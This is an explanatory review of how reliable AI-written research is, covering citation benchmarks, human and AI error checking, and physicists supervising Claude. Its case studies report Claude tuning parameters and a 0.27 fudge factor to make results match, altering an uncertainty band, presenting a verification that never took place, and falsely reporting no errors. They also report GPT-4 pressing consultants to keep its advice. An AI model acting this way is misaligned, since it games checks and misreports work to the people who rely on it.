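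Together, the two deep research products invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But nearly three-quarters of the deep research addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's product had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The combined rate therefore reflects Gemini's product more than deep research in general.

Dead links are easy to remove. When the researchers let models use a link checker while writing, GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and two other models also ended below 1%. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because the site blocked automated visits or charged for access. Most of those addresses opened in an ordinary browser.

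### Results from 2026

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in a search agent of their own and published the results in May 2026. These are four of the strongest:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
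| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

The last column is a strict measure. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they counted a claim as failed if the cited page did not address it or was unclear. Some of the failures will be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so a newer model does not always cite better.

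Longer searches made the citations less accurate. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still relevant. The researchers blame information overload. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents do well with one page but badly when they combine many. A long list of sources is therefore no reason to trust a report more.

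Perplexity built its own test from 100 tasks based on real user requests. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Perplexity's product had the best citation score, 64.6%, ahead of Gemini's at 51.5% and OpenAI's at 45.8%. The citation criteria mostly reward the use of primary documents, so 64.6% is not the share of claims that the sources support. The scores also depend on which model grades them. Perplexity's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although it came first with both.

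Anthropic's models lead Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026) leaderboard, last updated on 23 June 2026, and another Anthropic model graded them. Steel.dev warns that the choice of judge can change a score by 10 to 25 points. The leaderboard grades whole reports, so a high rank does not show that a system's citations are sound. All these results are for models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

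### When the source supports a false claim

A sentence can match its source and still be wrong. Suppose the council's report on school meals takes the cost per meal from a 2022 price list. The list supports the figure, but caterers have since raised their prices. *CompareDR* (2026), another test of deep research reports, therefore has its judging model assess separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does.

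Sources also disagree with each other. Haque and colleagues used a model to check reports by human analysts. One report said that Johnson & Johnson bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, and the model marked this as an error because a company filing implied a value of $6.5 billion. A report could cite a real source for either figure, so someone relying on the number needs to know what each one measures.

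The system may also have chosen its sources badly. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a finding from a test called DeepHalluBench that agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. But a claim may appear on many sites because they all copied one press release. Haque and colleagues sorted cited websites by trustworthiness. In the first report format, 45% of Grok's citations and 12% of OpenAI's were in the low-trust group. One report's source for the growth of Amazon's advertising revenue was a post on the social network X.

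### What to check first

The student annotators took about ten minutes per sentence, though they had to search the notes of several agents. At that pace, verifying the roughly 23 claims in a typical OpenAI stock report would take nearly four hours, so most readers have to choose which claims to check.

As in any review, the reader checks the most consequential claims first, including those without a citation. When a claim has none, the reader can ask the system for its source or search for one. The reader can do the same when a link is dead, since the claim may well be true. Software can find all the dead links in a report at once.

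For claims with a working link, the reader should look on the page for the exact number, date, name or condition in the sentence. In the results for GPT-5.4, about 52 of every 100 cited claims lacked support, but only about six cited a page on the wrong subject. Checking only whether each page is relevant would therefore catch at most about six of the 52 failures.

The few claims that matter most need more scrutiny even when the cited page supports them. The reader should check how old the page is, find the original document if the page repeats someone else's figure, and look for a second source that wasn't copied from the first.

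A reviewer can find some errors without opening any source. One report in the study by Haque and colleagues assumed 8% annual revenue growth, but its own table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years, or about 10% a year. Haque and colleagues suspect that the system researched the sections in parallel and never reconciled them, so any figure that appears in more than one section is worth checking for consistency.

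## Tests of how well people catch AI errors

Expert reviewers miss many of the errors in deep research reports, even when they take their time. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It asked specialists to check reports in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the claims they reviewed.

### Specialists and hidden test claims

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions on topics where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three deep research systems wrote reports on these questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The researchers picked about 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered most to its argument and those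 an automatic checker doubted. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, which at three reports per student implies only five specialists. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

Of the 143 hidden test claims, 120 were real sentences from reports that the researchers had altered to include an error. One alteration changed the number of antibiotic resistance genes in farm soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Another swapped the findings of two studies. A third changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main factor. The other 23 claims were true and narrow, and the researchers had checked them against their sources.

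Working without an AI checker, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their answers.

This figure is hard to interpret because most of the hidden claims were false. Specialists could mark a claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Huang and colleagues merge the last two into "unsupported" when they score AI checkers. They sort the hidden claims into the same two groups, so they presumably scored the specialists that way too. With only two groups, someone who marked every claim unsupported would have got 120 of the 143 right, or 84%.

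Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the batch were unsupported, so a person who rejected everything would have been wrong about nearly three-quarters of them. The specialists didn't know that the proportion was different among the hidden claims.

The detection rate is more informative, and the published figures put limits on it. A score of 60.8% means 87 right answers out of 143. If the specialists judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors. If they got every true claim wrong, they caught 87. Their detection rate was therefore between 53% and 73%, and probably towards the lower end, since specialists are unlikely to reject most true claims. Panko's average of 60% for spreadsheet inspection falls within this range.

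Five students are a small group, and real errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, although Huang and colleagues modelled the planted errors on mistakes they had found in real reports. They chose students because senior researchers in a pilot study often paid less attention to fine detail. The pilot also suggested three reasons the task is so hard: a single difficult claim could take hours, attention faded as the session went on, and people made more mistakes when a report was even slightly outside their speciality.

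### Judging a dispute instead of searching for errors

The same specialists then reviewed their answers in three more rounds. In each round, an AI checker searched the literature and gave a verdict on every claim, with reasons. Where the verdict differed from the current answer, the specialist compared the evidence for each and changed the answer only if the checker's evidence was stronger. The researchers warned the specialists that both their answers and the checkers' verdicts contained mistakes, but did not tell them how accurate each checker was.

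| Round | AI checker | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The specialists also judged each claim faster than in the first check, taking a little over half as long in round 1 and about 30% as long in the later rounds, partly because they already knew the material.

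In round 1, the specialists and the AI checker disagreed on 63 of the hidden claims. The checker was right about 40 of these and the specialist about 23. After comparing the checker's case with their own, the specialists were right on 51, or 81%. They would have been right on 63% if they had always sided with the checker and 37% if they had never changed their minds, so their own judgment improved on the checker's answers. They accepted 32 of the checker's 40 valid corrections and gave up a right answer only four times.

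Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the same project, attributes the improvement to reviewers comparing two concrete cases instead of starting from a blank page. A specialist who reads that one bacterial cell in 300 carries a resistance gene has to doubt the number, find the source, locate the right figure and convert the units. If a checker objects that the source gives one in 1,000, only the last two steps remain. The objection also narrows the search, because approving a long sentence requires checking every part of it, while one good piece of contrary evidence is enough to reject it.

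The specialists evidently knew enough to recognise the errors. About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed them the hidden claims and explained how they had made each one, and the specialists agreed with the intended answer on 99.3% of them. Being told the answer makes agreement more likely, but a blind test on other data supports the same conclusion. The AI checker DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the human answers to 90 of 200 claims in ExpertQA, an older collection of questions and AI responses. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either answer, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

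The disputes may not account for all of the rise from 60.8% to 90.9%. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an AI checker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the disputes from the effect of rechecking. The checkers also got stronger from round to round. In a separate test, AI models replaced the specialists as judges, and a weak model judging a strong one's verdicts did about as well as a strong model judging a weak one's. That suggests that the quality of the evidence the judge sees matters more than the judge's skill.

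### Why people accept wrong answers

The specialists wrote down their own verdicts before they saw the AI's. People using an assistant at work usually see its answer first, often without being warned that it may be wrong. These conditions make overreliance more likely.

In 2023, according to Harvard Business School, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. The researchers designed one task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. *C013 bcg beyond frontier* (2026), an online check of published claims, rates this result as substantially confirmed. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial doesn't show which tasks AI fails at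 now. But because the researchers assigned access to AI at random, the trial is good evidence that a wrong answer from AI can leave skilled people worse off than no answer.

People skip the check partly because nobody holds them responsible for it. Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants (*When humans stop thinking*, 2026). In the first, 200 people played marketing agency staff and approved or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the shop's instructions, one by claiming that it was open 24 hours a day and the other by offering free shipping on every order. Half the participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

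People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting one false post by 75% and the other by 60%, but had no significant effect on accepting the accurate posts. A second experiment gave 160 retail employees an AI summary that invented praise for a brand's colour options. The result was similar, and neither years of experience nor readiness to use AI made a significant difference.

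These effects are modest. In the first experiment, accountability and previous experience with AI together explained only 7% of the variation in complacency. Participants were randomly assigned their instructions, but the analysis used how accountable they said they felt, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the random assignment suggests. In later experiments, low accountability had a stronger effect when the task was both complex and part of a heavy workload. Holding people accountable for the result instead of for following the procedure weakened the link between complacency and a tendency to make errors. Axios reported that the main cause was nobody paying attention to the errors, but the study is about whether anyone is held accountable for them.

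Even people who question an answer may not get a fair test of it if they ask the same assistant. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied the chat logs of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's advice on which of a company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that, across the 4,339 prompts, GPT-4 tended to answer the first challenge with more statistics supporting its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the recommendation, then used a growing range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

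Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the full study included 244 consultants, so apparently fewer than a third of them tried to validate the output. The logs record what GPT-4 wrote when challenged. Without a comparison group, they cannot show how many consultants would have reached a better decision if it had conceded, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, which is good advice for any model. The *DeepFact* specialists also read arguments written by an AI, but they had a rival argument beside each one and didn't have to win a debate with the AI.

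In a survey of over 1,000 employed American adults, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). This is much weaker evidence than the experiments because people may not describe their own habits accurately, a company that sells an AI tool for writing CVs ran the survey, and the question covers trivial uses as well as important ones.

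### AI systems as error-finders

If people are better at judging objections than at finding errors, an AI system could supply the objections. Early results were mixed. Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). The models did better when told to look for errors than when told to write a general review.

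In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a stronger checker from two copies of GPT-5. The first copy lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that disagree between a table and the text, and the second removes false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of phrases when it had about 0.3 million.

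The researchers reviewed all 316 of the checker's objections to 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. To measure how much it missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, so a paper in which it finds no errors may still contain some. It found 67% of the planted errors in mathematics and 56% of those in the running text.

False alarms made up a small share of the checker's objections partly because the papers contained so many real mistakes. The checker raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, or about 0.9 per paper. If it raised as many in a paper with only one real error, which it would find 60% of the time, a reader would face an average of 0.6 valid objections and 0.9 false ones. False alarms would therefore make up a larger share of the objections to better drafts.

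The checkers find far fewer errors when the errors are chosen to be difficult. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors that undermined the main claims of machine-learning papers, then discarded every error that the model judged too easy or could find itself. This left only 7% of GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested on the 713 altered papers. Its first suggestion pointed to the planted error in 9% of papers, and one of its first ten did so in 39%.

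GPT-5 listed about 8.5 suspicious passages per paper, so a person would have to read roughly 22 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may have contained real mistakes that were already in the papers. Because the researchers had removed the easy errors, the 39% detection rate suggests that GPT-5 misses many subtle errors, but it doesn't measure how many errors GPT-5 would catch in ordinary papers.

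Checkers that look up evidence have a different trade-off. The table compares four of them from the *DeepFact* test. Its first column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| AI checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | about 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | about 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | about 75% | 12% |
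| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | about 80% | 8% |

SAFE looks for short matching snippets in search results and tends to reject a claim when it finds none. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts sources that are only loosely related to the subject. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details, at an estimated cost of $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking claims in groups of ten cuts this to $0.21 but lowers accuracy from 83% to 76%. The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval, because the answers used for scoring were partly based on its own objections. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the test too closely to the checkers that took part.

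### Errors that people and models share

An AI checker, like a second human reviewer, helps most when its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. In round 1 of the *DeepFact* experiment, the specialists were wrong about 56 of the 143 hidden claims and the AI checker was wrong about 39. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about roughly 15 claims. Both were actually wrong about 16, so the checker's mistakes were largely unrelated to the specialists'.

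The method can't correct an error when the specialist and the checker agree on a wrong answer, because there is no dispute to judge. All 16 of those claims stayed wrong in that round for this reason, so even perfect judgement of every dispute would have produced a score of only 89%.

Two AI models may be more like each other than either is like a person. In *FLAWS*, all five models had more trouble finding the errors from GPT-5 that remained after filtering than those from Gemini, although this could be because GPT-5's errors were filtered more strictly. GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had planted and then missed during filtering, under slightly more lenient scoring, while the other four models found between 14% and 28%. Running the same model again therefore catches some of what it missed the first time, and switching to another company's model is not necessarily better.

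Any number of models can miss an error if they rely on the same misleading source. One report in the *DeepFact* collection stated that some researchers train dedicated models to grade long texts, and cited a paper that attributes this to an earlier study. DeepFact-Eval found the statement in the cited paper and passed the claim. The human reviewer checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing models as judges instead of training one.

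## A physicist supervising Claude through a whole paper

In ordinary research, unlike in tests with planted errors, a reviewer doesn't know how many errors there are to find. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz reviewed a whole paper under these conditions in the last two weeks of December 2025, while Claude Opus 4.5 did the calculations and the writing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account, *Vibe Physics*, on its website. But Schwartz also put a flawed early draft online, so anyone can compare it with the final paper.

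### The problem and the rules

Schwartz chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear goal. He was confident he could do the calculation himself and therefore check every step. Anthropic's *Detailed Review of the Thrust/HJM Shoulder Paper* shows that Claude's first task was to summarise a 2022 paper Schwartz had co-written about two similar calculations.

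An electron colliding with a positron, its antimatter counterpart, produces a spray of particles. Physicists describe the spray's shape with a number called the C-parameter. The simplest prediction involves three particles, which can give a C-parameter of at most 3/4, so the prediction drops suddenly to zero there. The next correction adds a false spike just above that point. The project was to add up the terms that cause the spike, so that the prediction becomes smooth.

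Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the entire paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then set himself rules for supervising Claude. He could type instructions but not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 if it also came from text prompts alone. The three models drafted a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked in Claude Code, a program that lets it open files and run commands on the user's computer. It wrote a summary of each task so that it could look up the results later.

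By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The paper went through more than 110 versions in the two weeks.

### How the errors came to light

By 22 December the draft looked professional, with plausible equations and plots that matched expectations. Most of the errors in this table became apparent only when Schwartz began to question the draft.

| Error | How Schwartz found it |
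|---|---|
| Claude did 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage and announced that it was ready for the second | Comparing its progress with the plan |
| Formulas in the paper differed from Claude's own notes | Telling Claude to compare the paper with each task file |
| Forgotten sections, repetitions, and guesses presented as derivations | Reading the draft section by section |
| Parameters adjusted to make plots agree | Pressing Claude about one term |
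| An altered uncertainty band | Doubting a plot that looked too good |
| An assumed formula for low-energy radiation | Telling Claude to derive it from scratch |
| A central formula carried over from a different problem | Hours of his own checking |

Schwartz discovered the adjusted parameters because one term, containing the logarithm of 3, looked wrong to him. When he pressed Claude about it, Claude answered that it had been "just masking the problem". He investigated further and found that Claude had changed parameters in many places to make plots match, instead of looking for the mistakes that made them differ.

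Claude's alteration of the uncertainty band looked more deliberate. Physicists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying certain energy scales in the calculation and seeing how much the result changes. Schwartz had asked Claude to vary three scales, but Claude decided that one changed the result too much, left it out, and smoothed the curve. For the final version, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), Claude calculated the prediction for a grid of 495 combinations of settings and drew the band around all the valid results. The band was about 15% to 20% either way near the step. Schwartz remarks that the correct plot looks similar to the altered one, so a reader could not have told them apart by eye.

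The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. This formula splits the prediction into parts that a physicist can calculate separately: the initial collision, the three jets of particles that come out of it, and the low-energy or "soft" radiation. In the 22 December draft of *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation* (Schwartz, 2025), Claude had taken the jet part from the 2022 paper and only rescaled it. In the problems covered by the 2022 paper, a jet's effect depends only on its mass, but for the C-parameter it also depends on the direction in which the jet splits. The three jets lie in a plane, and a jet that splits within that plane has no effect, while one that splits out of it does.

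The borrowed formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He then needed hours to confirm it. In two sentences, he told Claude that "your collinear sector is wrong" (the part for particles travelling along the jets) and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so, and the formula worked.

### False verification and real checks

The December draft also reports a verification that never took place. Each part of the central formula depends on an arbitrary energy scale, and this dependence has to cancel when the parts combine. The numbers that describe the dependence must therefore satisfy an equation, which physicists use as a consistency check. The draft uses this equation to derive the soft number, 94/3. An appendix then gives a "direct calculation" of the same number, with the same result, and presents the agreement as a nontrivial check.

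The calculation in the appendix can't have produced the stated result, which depends on how many types of quark exist. Its last step is an integral over the directions in which a particle can fly off, and that integral contains only angles. The appendix leaves the evaluation of the integral to "a computer algebra system", and a reader who skipped that line would have seen nine pages of detailed mathematics leading to the expected result.

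The published paper actually calculates the soft number, without relying on the equation, and the result is different. With five types of quark, the jets' number (−40.6) and the soft number (12.5) add up to the collision's number (about −28.1), as the equation requires. With the jets' number from the December draft, −15.7, the sum would be −3.2 and the check would fail. An honest calculation of the soft number would therefore have exposed the error in the jets' number.

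Another standard check is to compare a new formula with known results in a simpler limit. This was less useful for finding this error because the December draft had the right leading coefficients near the step, even though their derivation was wrong. They match those in the published paper and agree with a 1997 analysis by Catani and Webber and with a computer simulation. When Schwartz asked Claude to show how its formulas reduced to the simpler limit, it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

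Schwartz had to name each check himself. Once he did, Claude knew what he meant and finished in about five minutes, while a student new to the check might have needed two weeks. Every check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. He thinks Claude did not run the checks unprompted because it didn't know which ones mattered and was treating its existing formula as correct.

Asking Claude in general terms to look for errors worked less well. It tended to stop after finding one, so Schwartz repeated the request until it found nothing new. But at one point Claude reported no remaining errors while the central formula was still wrong. When he pressed harder, Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. GPT-4, by contrast, defended its recommendation when the Boston Consulting Group consultants pressed it. A user can't tell from either reaction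 whether the original answer was right.

Schwartz also used the models to check each other. He had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. They caught errors in Claude's work, Claude caught errors in GPT's, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which was for the soft radiation. Agreement among all three was a good sign that a result was correct, but Schwartz found a few calculations in which all three had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, and a stray logarithm of 4π remained until he fixed it.

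Models from three companies differ in at least some of their mistakes. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), a project on a mathematical problem about the proof software Isabelle, an agent instead peer-reviewed its own work. It overlooked many missing definitions, wrong assumptions and other slips, which only the human expert found.

### Who did what

Schwartz chose the problem, decided which checks to run, diagnosed the serious errors and took responsibility for the result. Claude did nearly all the algebra, wrote and ran the code, made the figures and drafted the text. It also found that a misprint in an earlier paper made a formula's value too small.

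The December draft lists Claude as an author, and its statement of contributions says only that Schwartz "conceived and directed the project". The published statement adds that he guided the AI assistants, validated the calculations and is fully responsible for the content. Schwartz had wanted to keep Claude as a co-author, but arXiv does not allow it. The published statement still credits Claude with all the calculations, although GPT solved one of the central integrals.

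Another physicist, David Shih, divided a project in much the same way. According to Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, Shih had the idea of treating simplifying equations like unscrambling a Rubik's Cube, and Claude Code did all the hands-on work. It sometimes repeated errors, so Shih had to check it closely.

Schwartz estimates that the C-parameter paper would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. With Claude it took two weeks. He calls this a tenfold gain, which is near the top of the six- to elevenfold range that his estimate for working without AI implies. Nobody did the same project without AI for comparison, and experts can misjudge how long a project would have taken. The gain would also have been smaller for someone who needed more than a few hours to diagnose the problem with the central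 formula. Someone who never diagnosed it would have finished sooner, but the time saved would have been worthless.

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* compares human and AI work with less guesswork, because people and an AI agent both wrote a solution. The agent's version took two hours of computing, $70 and a day of expert review, while the human version took about five days and was clearer.

### A second case, with a reference program

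Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes a similar project with a log of what went wrong. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Claude Code wrote about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster. Claude could test its numbers against correct ones from CLASS-PT, an established program that does the same calculation. Schwartz's project had no such check for its central result.

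Nguyen logged 15 problems and credits Claude with solving ten of them alone. Most were errors in copying an algorithm or matching a convention. The tests showed a clear difference from the reference, and Claude compared intermediate results until it found the cause. Two more problems were solved faster because Nguyen noticed numbers of the wrong size. Tests that compared only the shapes of curves could not detect this.

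The other three needed a physicist, and the longest of them held up the project for 33 sessions. Six of the program's nine outputs were wrong by 8% to 86%, and each change Claude made improved one and worsened another. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the positions of galaxies. The galaxies' motion blurs this pattern by an amount that depends on the direction of view, but Claude had assumed equal blurring in all directions when it built the program, so no choice of coefficients could make the program work.

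Nguyen told Claude that its design might be the problem and asked it to think again. Claude reaffirmed the design and returned to the coefficients. When Nguyen named the physical effect, Claude rebuilt the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. Claude had found the relevant part of CLASS-PT in its first sessions but had not connected it with the failing tests. A general instruction to reconsider was not enough in this case, much as Claude had missed the error in Schwartz's central formula during its general searches for errors.

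Claude tried correction factors between 0 and 1 to remove the remaining discrepancy and kept 0.27, which brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference. The project had a written rule against fudge factors, but Claude treated this one as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory. It had no basis there, and because Claude had tuned it to one set of assumptions about the universe, it would have given wrong predictions for others. Setting it to zero produced errors that pointed to a fault in the underlying formula. Rejecting the number was the second intervention that needed a physicist. The third was identifying the correct formula, and the repair took three lines of code.

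The count of ten is higher than the row-by-row log supports. Nguyen marks 11 events there as autonomous, but one is a change to a test and another is Claude's introduction of the 0.27, which leaves nine repairs. Nguyen attributed some events from memory, because the log does not record who proposed each fix, and accepts that a stricter count would total 13 or 14 events.

Nguyen concludes that the method of supervision mattered more than the model's ability, but the project can't establish that because it had one supervisor and no comparison with a stronger model. It also doesn't show how often a supervisor's advice is wrong, because Nguyen stepped in only when Claude was stuck. The practical suggestions are better supported. One is to ask what each tuned number stands for. Another is to call in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which Nguyen estimates would have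 ended the long search at about session 30 instead of session 56.

### Later models

Both supervisors could have done the physics themselves. A reviewer satisfied by plausible equations and matching plots would probably have accepted Schwartz's December draft and Nguyen's 0.27. Both projects used models that are now out of date, and newer ones need much less help with long calculations.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents took two AI research projects from literature review to finished paper. People dealt with access and technical problems, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the 11 people surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The scientific weaknesses were harder to remove. An expert called a measure in one paper "weak and potentially circular", and the agent had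 already questioned in its final review whether the measure captured what it was supposed to.

AI has quickly become better at physics calculations. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, recounts challenging AI companies to do a particle-physics calculation that seemed out of reach because it required so much computation. Claude completed it within a month. On the blog 4gravitons, von Hippel puts the cost at about $1,000 and describes the work as a significant next step in an existing research programme, done without much guidance. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports on a test made from unpublished results, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. In preliminary results in September, the best models solved about 60%, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. In November,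 Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes (Anthropic, *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes*, 2026).

Schwartz now uses AI for all his research and usually runs four or five projects at once. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes looking for problems that suit Claude instead of pushing it through ones that don't. Claude found uses for the same exact calculations in ecology, genetics and other fields. Many were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists redirected the work. This fits Schwartz's earlier view that AI lacks research taste.

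Some of the errors from December 2025 recur in newer tests. In some runs of *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a November test of agents on complete physics projects, an agent noticed that it was wrong and later forgot. In others, the agent began with a false assumption and never found its mistake. One task mentioned a particular regime of interacting atoms. A specialist would have recognised this as a reason to simplify the equations or discard some of the data, but the agents read it and did neither.

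## Machine-written mathematics and what people still check

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI research assistant called Aletheia on 700 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) count 13 of the problems as addressed. Five answers seemed to be new, and the other eight had earlier solutions in the literature. To arrive at this count, mathematicians had to check whether each proof was valid, whether it answered the question Erdős had in mind, and whether somebody had already published it. A computer can check validity completely if the proof is in a formal language, but whether the result answers the intended question and is new still has to be checked another way.

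### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary English and used a language model to discard those that looked wrong, leaving 212 proofs. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and reached a clear verdict on the other 200.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
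| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Thirteen out of 700 is not quite a success rate, because nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia had discarded, and some of those may have been right. The count of flawed answers is approximate, because most of the initial graders were working outside their speciality and put speed ahead of accuracy.

Nearly four in five of the technically correct answers missed the point of the problem. Usually a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia picked the wrong one, because nobody had given it the database's conventions. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different operations. In other cases, the database or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. The database's version of problem 75 matched one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but outside experts then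 pointed out that the paper's wording was flawed.

Checking for earlier solutions and for each problem's intended meaning took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to five as they and outside experts searched further. The answer to problem 1089 was a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition. Aletheia's reasoning logs showed no sign of copying in such cases, but Feng and colleagues cannot rule out that it had learned the solutions in training. They think none of the five new results would merit a research paper on its own.

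AI literature searches can also interfere with later ones. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes an effort to post the results of such searches on a site for open problems. Later searches treated those posts as authoritative, which made it harder to find papers that earlier searches had missed.

### What a proof checker establishes

A formal proof would have exposed the 137 flawed answers but not the 50 misreadings, because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

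In Lean, the most widely used language for this work, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which anyone can search for. When the kernel accepts a proof without gaps, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call this derivational validity. They distinguish it from representational fidelity, which means that the formal statement accurately expresses the original question, and from epistemic significance, which means that the result is new and matters.

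Klowden and Tao show how easily a formal statement can fail to match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept it as a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

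The order of the words "for every" and "there is" can also change a statement:

- For every whole number *n*, there is a whole number *m* greater than *n*.
- There is a whole number *m* such that, for every whole number *n*, *m* is greater than *n*.

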